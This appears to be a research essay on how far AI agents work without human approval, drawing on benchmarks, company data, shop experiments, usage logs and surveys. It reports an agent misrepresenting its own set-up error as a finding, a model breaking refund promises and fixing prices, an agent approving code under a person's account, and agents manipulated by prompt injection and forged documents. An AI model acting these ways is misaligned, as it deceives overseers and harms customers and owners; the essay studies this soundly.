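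The requirements that agents miss may also be the hardest to check. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the conclusion alone and would have had to check the set-up. Delegating a task saves little time if checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the work.

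This makes adoption more abrupt than the rise in scores. An agent can improve from 65% to 90% and still need a person to check everything, until a small further gain lets the person stop. Epoch has already seen this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch has partly automated that step and dropped it from the evaluation. Dropping tasks that agents now do well also makes the average score understate their progress.

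Fortune (2026) reports MIT research in which models of late 2025 produced minimally sufficient work on roughly 65% of workplace tasks. This figure is the share of whole tasks that met a low standard, whereas Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements met. For "superior" work, the success rate in the MIT research never exceeded 50%.

In an earlier Epoch AI trial, in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could take over his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how a browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, tried to copy an article from Google Docs to Substack, an outside publishing platform, and got stuck on the footnotes. Ho gave a 10% chance that an agent could complete the whole transfer by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He gave a 50% chance that AI could write a publishable article from supplied data by late 2028 or early 2029.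 These forecasts predate the large gains on the Remote Labor Index, so he might well choose earlier dates now.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can study what happens when their own researchers hand work to agents. In September 2026 OpenAI described using an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In the same post it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

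OpenAI's November update reports how often agents completed tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate doubled from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If buying follows the same pattern, agents will be able to monitor timber prices well before they can be trusted to place orders.

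The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that agents were automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research process from end to end.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from Google and OpenAI data that the well-known benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converted the models' general capability scores into METR-style horizons, the results were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools.

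OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the two rates for each month, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out his adjustments and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the two ranges that define it. The result is also consistent with his claim that OpenAI's 80% figure has grown far more slowly than expected from the benchmarks. The 50% length more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% length hardly changed.

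The strongest reply to Naam is that METR and OpenAI may be timing different people. METR's task lengths are based on how long a newcomer takes, which may be 5 to 18 times as long as an insider. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers, correcting for this difference would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold, or three to ten months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Naam accepts that timing could account for a factor of ten. OpenAI's September post defines task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of the correction applies.

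The longer horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The timing difference alone could explain a gap of that size, although the October models were newer than Mythos Preview and presumably better.

The difference in speed between insiders and newcomers cannot explain the slow growth, however. If insiders are always ten times faster, every horizon shrinks tenfold and the doubling time stays the same. Task selection is a better explanation, because researchers who see agents improving may give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate. Selection can also raise the success rate if researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate those. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan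 casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement.

Naam is probably right that agents need far more supervision at work than the benchmark charts suggest, but his case for slow growth is weaker. OpenAI could test that case by giving successive models the same set of past research tasks. The results would still cover only software work, done on computers the company controls and with no dishonest suppliers.

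### Shops, suppliers and other agents

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods. At one point it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

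In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money, but people could still talk the agent into mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic had also added a second agent as a manager to impose discipline. When the shopkeeping agent asked to be lenient with a customer, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused.

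Reporters at The Wall Street Journal were much harder on the version of the shop in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation. When a manager agent stopped this, they used forged board documents to strip the manager of its authority. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Most customers would not try to break the shop as the reporters did, but a professional fraudster would have more to gain than they had and could try the same trick on thousands of shops.

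Simulations let researchers repeat such a trial many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Some runs failed because the agent never recovered from a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that goods had arrived when they had not. In one run, an agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures did not coincide with the agents' working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

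The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Agents can also be dishonest themselves. Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a refund that it never sent and, in a version with competing machines, arranged to fix prices with its rivals.

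Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents order meals or home repairs from businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better product. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false credentials, invented reviews or prompt injection. Several models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulators under some attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks.

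In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings for real money on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better terms, and those with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The trial shows that agents can settle many small trades without approval for each one, at least among colleagues who have little reason to cheat. A workshop using a cheaper, weaker agent might likewise overpay every merchant without noticing.

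One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more ambitious trial, which began in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was told to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The agent considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The agent did a lot of work unattended, but most of it was done before any customer could haggle, complain or refuse to pay. The income target will take a year to test.

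### Which failures come from openness

Some of these failures reflect a lack of skill and would have happened even if everyone the agent dealt with had been honest. The shopkeeper would still have sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored the $100 offer, and the buyers in Microsoft's market would still have taken the first offer. Within a year, better models and a simple pricing rule had removed most of the shop's losses, so trends from closed tests are a reasonable guide to how quickly such failures will disappear.

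Manipulation and fraud are harder to forecast because the people who gain from them can change tactics in response to the agent, which changes the difficulty of the task. An eight-hour programming problem stays the same when a better model arrives, but a fraudster whose forged invoice fails can try a forged court order. Microsoft's scripted attacks could show how quickly successive models improve against a fixed set of tricks, but not how models would do against people who invent new ones, which a doubling time for open environments would have to measure.

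Agents drift over long runs both because they lack skill and because people deceive them. Vending-Bench's agents lost their way without anyone deceiving them, so lack of skill explains some of the drift, and skill seems to be improving. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. But code that does not work usually produces an error message, which helps an agent get back on course, while an agent running a shop may get no such signal for weeks. Customers can also plant false information in the shop's records, as the Journal's reporters did, and it can stay there because nobody resets the shop overnight.

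An agent's owner can limit some of these losses without waiting for a better model. Project Vend's pricing rule worked because the agent had to follow it however persuasive the customer was, and a spending limit in the bank's software would work similarly. Adding another agent as a supervisor helped less, since people could manipulate the supervisor too.

### Robots

Robots show a similar difference between real work and open surroundings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is a real workplace, but its operators control which parts arrive and who comes near the robot. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would get about 20 wrong, which is manageable if a worker is close by.

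General-purpose language models can now control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. These models are also improving quickly. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Neither simulation includes members of the public, whose behaviour self-driving cars must handle on every trip.

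## What usage logs show about the autonomy agents are given

Usage logs are the best evidence about when people let agents act alone, because they record how much freedom ordinary users give their agents, rather than how much researchers allow in a trial. The companies that sell the agents hold most of these logs, and what they have published is mainly about programming.

### How long agents run, and who approves

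Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources. The first is sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a job from the first instruction to the last. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API, which connects their products to Claude. The API sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one call to the next, so it may see that an agent sent an email without seeing what led up to it.

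Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

Those two figures are not a sound basis for calculating a doubling time, because the percentile also depends on who is using the product. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns doubles and all the new ones are short, the 99.9th percentile drops to what used to be the 99.8th, even if existing users behave as before. Anthropic suggests the growth in users as one reason for the fall, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

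When these logs were recorded, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

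That is plausible, but part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect which users kept going. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Watching an agent also works less well outside programming. The workshop owner can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes reading the wrong merchant's catalogue, but a payment may go through before anyone can interrupt it.

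### What a million tool calls contain

Anthropic had Claude label each call in the API sample. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Of all actions, 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

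If every call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time. The actual chance varies by job, because an agent that answers customers takes an irreversible action with every reply, while one that edits code may never take any.

People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and the harder tasks may also come from experienced users, who delegate more.

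These labels have several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The sample comes from one provider. Claude judged each call from its immediate context and could not see whether a customer had someone check the result later, so the figures may understate human review. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

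Logs can also understate agents' autonomy, because a recorded approval may not have come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account, so a count of approvals would have credited the tech lead with all 71.

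The February figures give little indication of whether agents have passed the second threshold, at which most of their actions outside software engineering happen without per-action approval. About half the calls were outside software, and 27% of all calls had no apparent human involvement. The unattended share of calls outside software could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the unattended calls were in software, to about 54%, which would pass the threshold, if none were. A person can also be "involved" without approving each action, so the share of all calls that were unapproved is probably higher than 27%.

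The February figures are even less informative about actions that are hard to undo. The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible calls, but the overall 73% doesn't show how many of them a person approved, because it would be nearly the same if people had approved all or none of them.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that models can handle significantly more autonomy than users grant them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, unattended use could spread quickly without further improvement in the models.

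One of its arguments is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly while Anthropic released several new models. If capability alone determined how long agents ran, the length of these turns should have jumped at each release. The smooth increase is good evidence that something else matters, such as growing trust or a better product. It does not show that the agents would have succeeded if users had let them run longer.

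Anthropic also compares its logs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in the logs lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things, and this difference explains most of the gap. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a five-hour human task in an hour, which is not far above 42 minutes.

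The five-hour figure also assumes a 50% success rate. At 80%, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes of human work, which the agent would finish in five or six minutes at the same speed. By that standard, the users with the longest turns were giving the agent more than it could reliably handle. The 45-second median doesn't support the case for an overhang either, since a user who asks for a small task, such as fixing a typo, isn't limiting the agent's autonomy.

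Usage data from Anthropic's own staff is more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, which could explain both changes.

A cleaner test would keep the model the same and change only the permission. Nobody has published exactly that experiment, but later in 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default setting, and OpenAI compared its own staff with its customers.

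### Software takes over the approving

Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and the company worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the user before they take effect. Harmless steps, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the review. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not its explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad decision.

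If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user. Auto mode counts as working without per-action approval from a person. It is close to the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, where the user hears only about exceptions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did object when there was something substantial to decide. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

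Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6%.

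The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing a change it wanted to make. Auto mode did somewhat worse in the March evaluation, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, the study badly weakens the case for per-action approval as most people practise it, and other companies could use the same argument to drop it.

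On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending its use well beyond programming. The Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

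When the company changed the default setting, users who had not chosen otherwise suddenly stopped approving individual actions. In the February data, the rate of automatic approval took 750 sessions to double, so a forecaster who extended that curve would have expected trust to build slowly, user by user.

The change also provides better evidence of an overhang. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, far more than one would expect from a slightly better model. But some of the difference may reflect who was using auto mode. The article appeared a week before the new default took effect, so the figure presumably comes from people who had chosen auto mode, perhaps because they had long jobs to run.

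### Where users still want to be asked

Auto mode gives an agent much more freedom inside its user's systems than outside them. The classifier's trusted list contains only the code project the agent is working in, unless the user adds to it. The classifier is designed to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An agent ordering oak would run into these restrictions as soon as it tried to pay a merchant.

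The customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. But when Claude reviews another person's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he does not want Claude to communicate with other people for him. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies by hand each action the agent takes on live infrastructure.

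Three customers in a company's promotional article use auto mode daily, but even though they are enthusiasts, they still approve each action when the work reaches other people or is hard to reverse. They are not a representative sample. A workshop owner with the same habits would let an agent compare timber prices all night but would read its letter to the merchant before it was sent. If other users have the same habits, logs of programming sessions would show unattended work becoming normal well before it did in open environments.

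### The same agents, inside and outside OpenAI

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The figures below are for June. "Output tokens" are the small units in which models produce text.

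| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who ran a saved workflow that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what the model can do, because people with access to the same model use it in very different ways. These differences suggest that much depends on the workplace, such as whether the agent can reach the relevant files and whether anyone has time to review its work. This supports the idea of an overhang, but a lack of connections and staff training may hold outside users back as much as a lack of trust.

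Once those obstacles are gone, a willing organisation can go from almost no use of agents to heavy use in about four months. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. An ordinary law firm would probably take longer, because OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and its staff have unlimited use of Codex.

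Users are also asking agents to do longer tasks. The share of people on personal plans who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The agent may have failed at many of these requests. A model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of users, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

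On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent average was about 71 hours a day. That is possible only with several agents working at once, and one person can't approve every step at that pace.

Measures of parallel use depend heavily on definitions. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported in early June that more than 60% of Codex users ran tasks in parallel at some point in the day. The paper by Johnston and colleagues, which covers a week ending nine days later, found that about two thirds of outside users never did so. It counts only tasks in separate threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds, which may explain part of the difference. Combining the two figures into a trend would misleadingly show a sharp fall in parallel use within two weeks.

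### When people run out of attention

The same trend is further advanced among Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

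Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. An agent that never had to wait could in principle do five times as much in the same session. That is a strong incentive to let agents work without asking, although some of the waiting is for new instructions, which they would need anyway.

People have so far kept more control over the goal than over the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about five for people who seemed new to the kind of task and about twelve for experts. This pattern suits programming, where there are usually several acceptable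 ways to reach the goal. But when an agent buys oak, the method includes what it tells the merchant and how much it offers, and the owner may care about both.

That study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, meaning that a program starts the agent and no one has to be watching. The Codex running times also exclude jobs run from batch scripts. Both companies' figures therefore miss some of the most autonomous use of their products.

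Independent researchers can now examine some of this using *AgentLogs* (2026), a public dataset of several hundred thousand sessions in which agents worked on the cloud service of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Each log includes the request, the agent's reasoning and every action with its result, so researchers can check a label like "person involved" against what happened. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot, and they too are about software.

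### Agents that companies build for themselves

Companies that build their own agents tend to give them less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and carried out 20 case studies, across 26 fields. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Reliability was the developers' biggest problem. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which cites the study, adds that practitioners deliberately limit autonomy to keep their systems stable.

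With 86 respondents, the 68% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The bigger problem is that the finding is old. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists a fourth version of the study, accepted for a 2026 conference, but the ten-step finding was already in the 2025 paper and predates most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is most useful as a baseline for measuring how quickly businesses relax their limits. Repeating the survey with the same questions would help a forecaster more than another year of coding logs.

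An agent limited to ten steps can still do harm. The workshop's agent can find a merchant and empty the account within ten steps if the last one is a payment. Which actions an agent may take matters more than how many, but developers seldom write this down. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites an analysis of 10,008 code repositories in which fewer than 1% of the files that configure agents declared any permission boundaries. The analysis reports this as an indicative result, and some developers will have set limits elsewhere, such as in the agent's login.

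Staufer and colleagues' inventory of 30 released agents records how much autonomy and control each one offers and how it interacts with other systems. Such an inventory can show what makers permit, but it lists each product once, however many users it has. The 2025 edition also substantially revised the 2024 criteria, so the difference between the two editions is a poor measure of growth.

### What the logs miss on the open web

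People were using agents on the open web well before auto mode. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found people using Perplexity's browser agent for shopping, travel, work and learning. A provider's log can show that the agent opened a shop's page and tried to order, but that doesn't establish that the shop wanted the agent there. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity and later blocked Meta's Muse.

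Agents that hobbyists run for themselves are even harder to track. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer and can use models from different companies, so a model provider sees only the calls that reach its own API. The limitation that kept Anthropic from linking calls into sessions would also make it hard to reconstruct what one of these agents did over a week, or which strangers and other agents it dealt with.

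Measuring the third threshold, at which an ordinary business deals daily with strangers' agents, requires counts from businesses. Websites can reliably count only the agents that identify themselves, so their counts are a minimum, and growth in those counts can be misleading. If agent visits doubled in a year while the share that identified themselves rose from 20% to 40%, recorded visits would quadruple.

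A controlled entrance such as Walmart's gateway for Muse avoids this problem, but only for the agents that use it.

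## What companies say in surveys

Company surveys cover purchasing, finance and customer service, which hardly appear in the programming logs. But they record what managers believe about their agents rather than what the agents did, and managers' answers varied widely in 2026. The IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human sign-off, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. The cloud consultancy Caylent (2026) found that 59.5% were running agents autonomously "in production", meaning in real operations, not trials.

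Other sponsors asked different questions. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) sorts companies by how widely they have adopted agents. KPMG counts companies that are deploying or developing agents, according to Blake's *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (2026). The services company Genpact asked who has the final say over agents' actions, according to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*. The technology site VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live software after automated checks alone. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) gives the August results.

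| Sponsor | Sample | Date | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, in Sostav | Over 1,300 executives, 25 countries | 2026 | Agents making decisions across several functions without human sign-off | 10% allow it |
| Deloitte | 501 US leaders, all at companies at least piloting agents | April to June 2026 | Stage of adoption | 42% testing or with a few deployments, 43% expanding across functions, 15% scaled |
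| Genpact, in Express Computer | 545 senior executives, 11 industries | Published April 2026 | Whether people give final approval to most actions | Nearly 80% say yes |
| VentureBeat, in Plumb | 140 readers and panel members | August 2026 | Agents putting code or system changes into production on automated checks alone | 56% of those with autonomous agents allow it or plan to within a year |
| Caylent | 200 leaders at US and Canadian companies with 1,000 or more employees | Published August 2026 | Running agents autonomously in production | 59.5% |
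| KPMG, in Blake | Companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Third quarter of 2026 | "Deploying or developing" agents | 62% |

Official statistics don't yet show how many companies use autonomous agents. The US Census Bureau's business survey covers more than 1.2 million firms (Fortune, 2025), but its adoption figures are for AI in general, so a workshop that has a chatbot draft its adverts would probably count as a user.

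### Why the answers run from 10% to over 60%

Survey results depend heavily on what respondents count as an agent. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, by the software company ChapsVision (2026), used a strict definition and found autonomous agents in full production at only 10% of large enterprises. It also found that most companies were using assistants or AI that follows a set workflow, and that 84% of leaders had come across chatbots marketed as agents.

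Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a much broader survey by the consultancy Avanade, which asked 3,600 managers about five kinds of AI, including chatbots and older process automation. For each kind, between 54% and 59% said it could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. These figures are suspiciously close, since software that copies invoice data between systems has run unattended for years, while a text generator usually waits for a prompt. The managers may have been giving a general impression of their company's AI.

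The meaning of "production" varies just as much. Among Caylent's own 200 respondents, 59.5% had agents running autonomously in production, but only 23.5% had deployed them broadly across engineering and operations. A company with a single agent that restarts crashed servers would count toward the 59.5%. KPMG's 62% includes companies whose agents are still in development. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports 85%, but this combines companies that already deploy agents at scale with those that say they are fully prepared to.

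The choice of respondents also matters. Deloitte included only companies that were at least piloting agents, so its 15% would be lower across all companies. If 80% of all companies were at least piloting agents, it would be 12%. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* found agents in production at 60% of organisations, and warns that this may look high because it deliberately sampled technical staff.

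Answers can also vary by job within the same kind of company. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports that 62% of engineering leaders, but only 52% of the people building the systems, said their agents had automated rollbacks or kill switches. With 260 respondents, that gap could be due to chance, but leaders also gave more positive answers about two other safeguards. Executives, who answered most of the surveys in the table, probably overstate how much control their companies have over their agents.

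Nearly all the sponsors sell something related to agents, but this does not push every result upwards. A company can advertise by showing that everyone else already has agents or by showing that most companies need help with them. Caylent, which helps companies build and run AI systems, announced that the debate over adopting agents was over. ChapsVision, which sells software that organises company knowledge for AI, blames low adoption partly on "immature knowledge infrastructure".

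The answers are much closer together when only wide or largely unsupervised use counts. TCS and ChapsVision both found 10%, Deloitte 15% and Caylent 23.5%, while about 20% of Genpact's respondents did not require human approval for most actions. G2's *Bounded Autonomy* is an exception. It found that 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised, although 77% required human approval for sensitive work. I would not rely on any one of these figures, but together they suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of large companies gave agents wide freedom in 2026.

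### Did companies become more cautious in August?

VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the fall. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives July's sample as 108 people. In August, 16% of the 140 respondents worked at organisations without autonomous agents. If the share was similar in July, the percentages are based on about 91 people in July and 118 in August. For random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, which is smaller than the 19-point fall.

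The larger share of senior buyers cannot explain the drop either. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. But these buyers were more permissive than other respondents, so having more of them should have raised the figure by about two points. Among these buyers, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

However, VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two months. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August survey probably reached different kinds of companies, which could also explain much of the fall in permission.

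VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), helps show what changed between June and August. Its results, from 157 respondents, are best compared with those for all 140 August respondents, including those without autonomous agents.

| Production changes without human review | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow them for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards them within 12 months | 33% | 20% |
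| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The share of companies that already allow unreviewed changes fell from 34% to 27%, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points. The changes in plans and refusals are both outside it. If companies did become more cautious, they changed their plans more than their practice, and a forecaster can reasonably treat current practice as roughly steady at 30%.

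Other surveys have swung just as sharply in the opposite direction. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that KPMG's global survey of 2,145 leaders put adoption of agents at 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and 56% in the second. According to PYMNTS (2026), the share of product chiefs who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% to 63.3% over three months in 2025. A doubling time calculated from either pair of figures would be implausibly short.

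KPMG's separate US series is also unreliable from one quarter to the next. It rose from 53% to 62% in the third quarter of 2026, but if the samples were as small as the 130 leaders KPMG surveyed in late 2025, the margin of error on that change is about 12 points. The longer rise is too large to be sampling error. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) gives 11% in early 2025 and 42% two quarters later. Those figures count companies that had deployed agents, though, so the looser wording behind the 62% figure may account for some of the increase.

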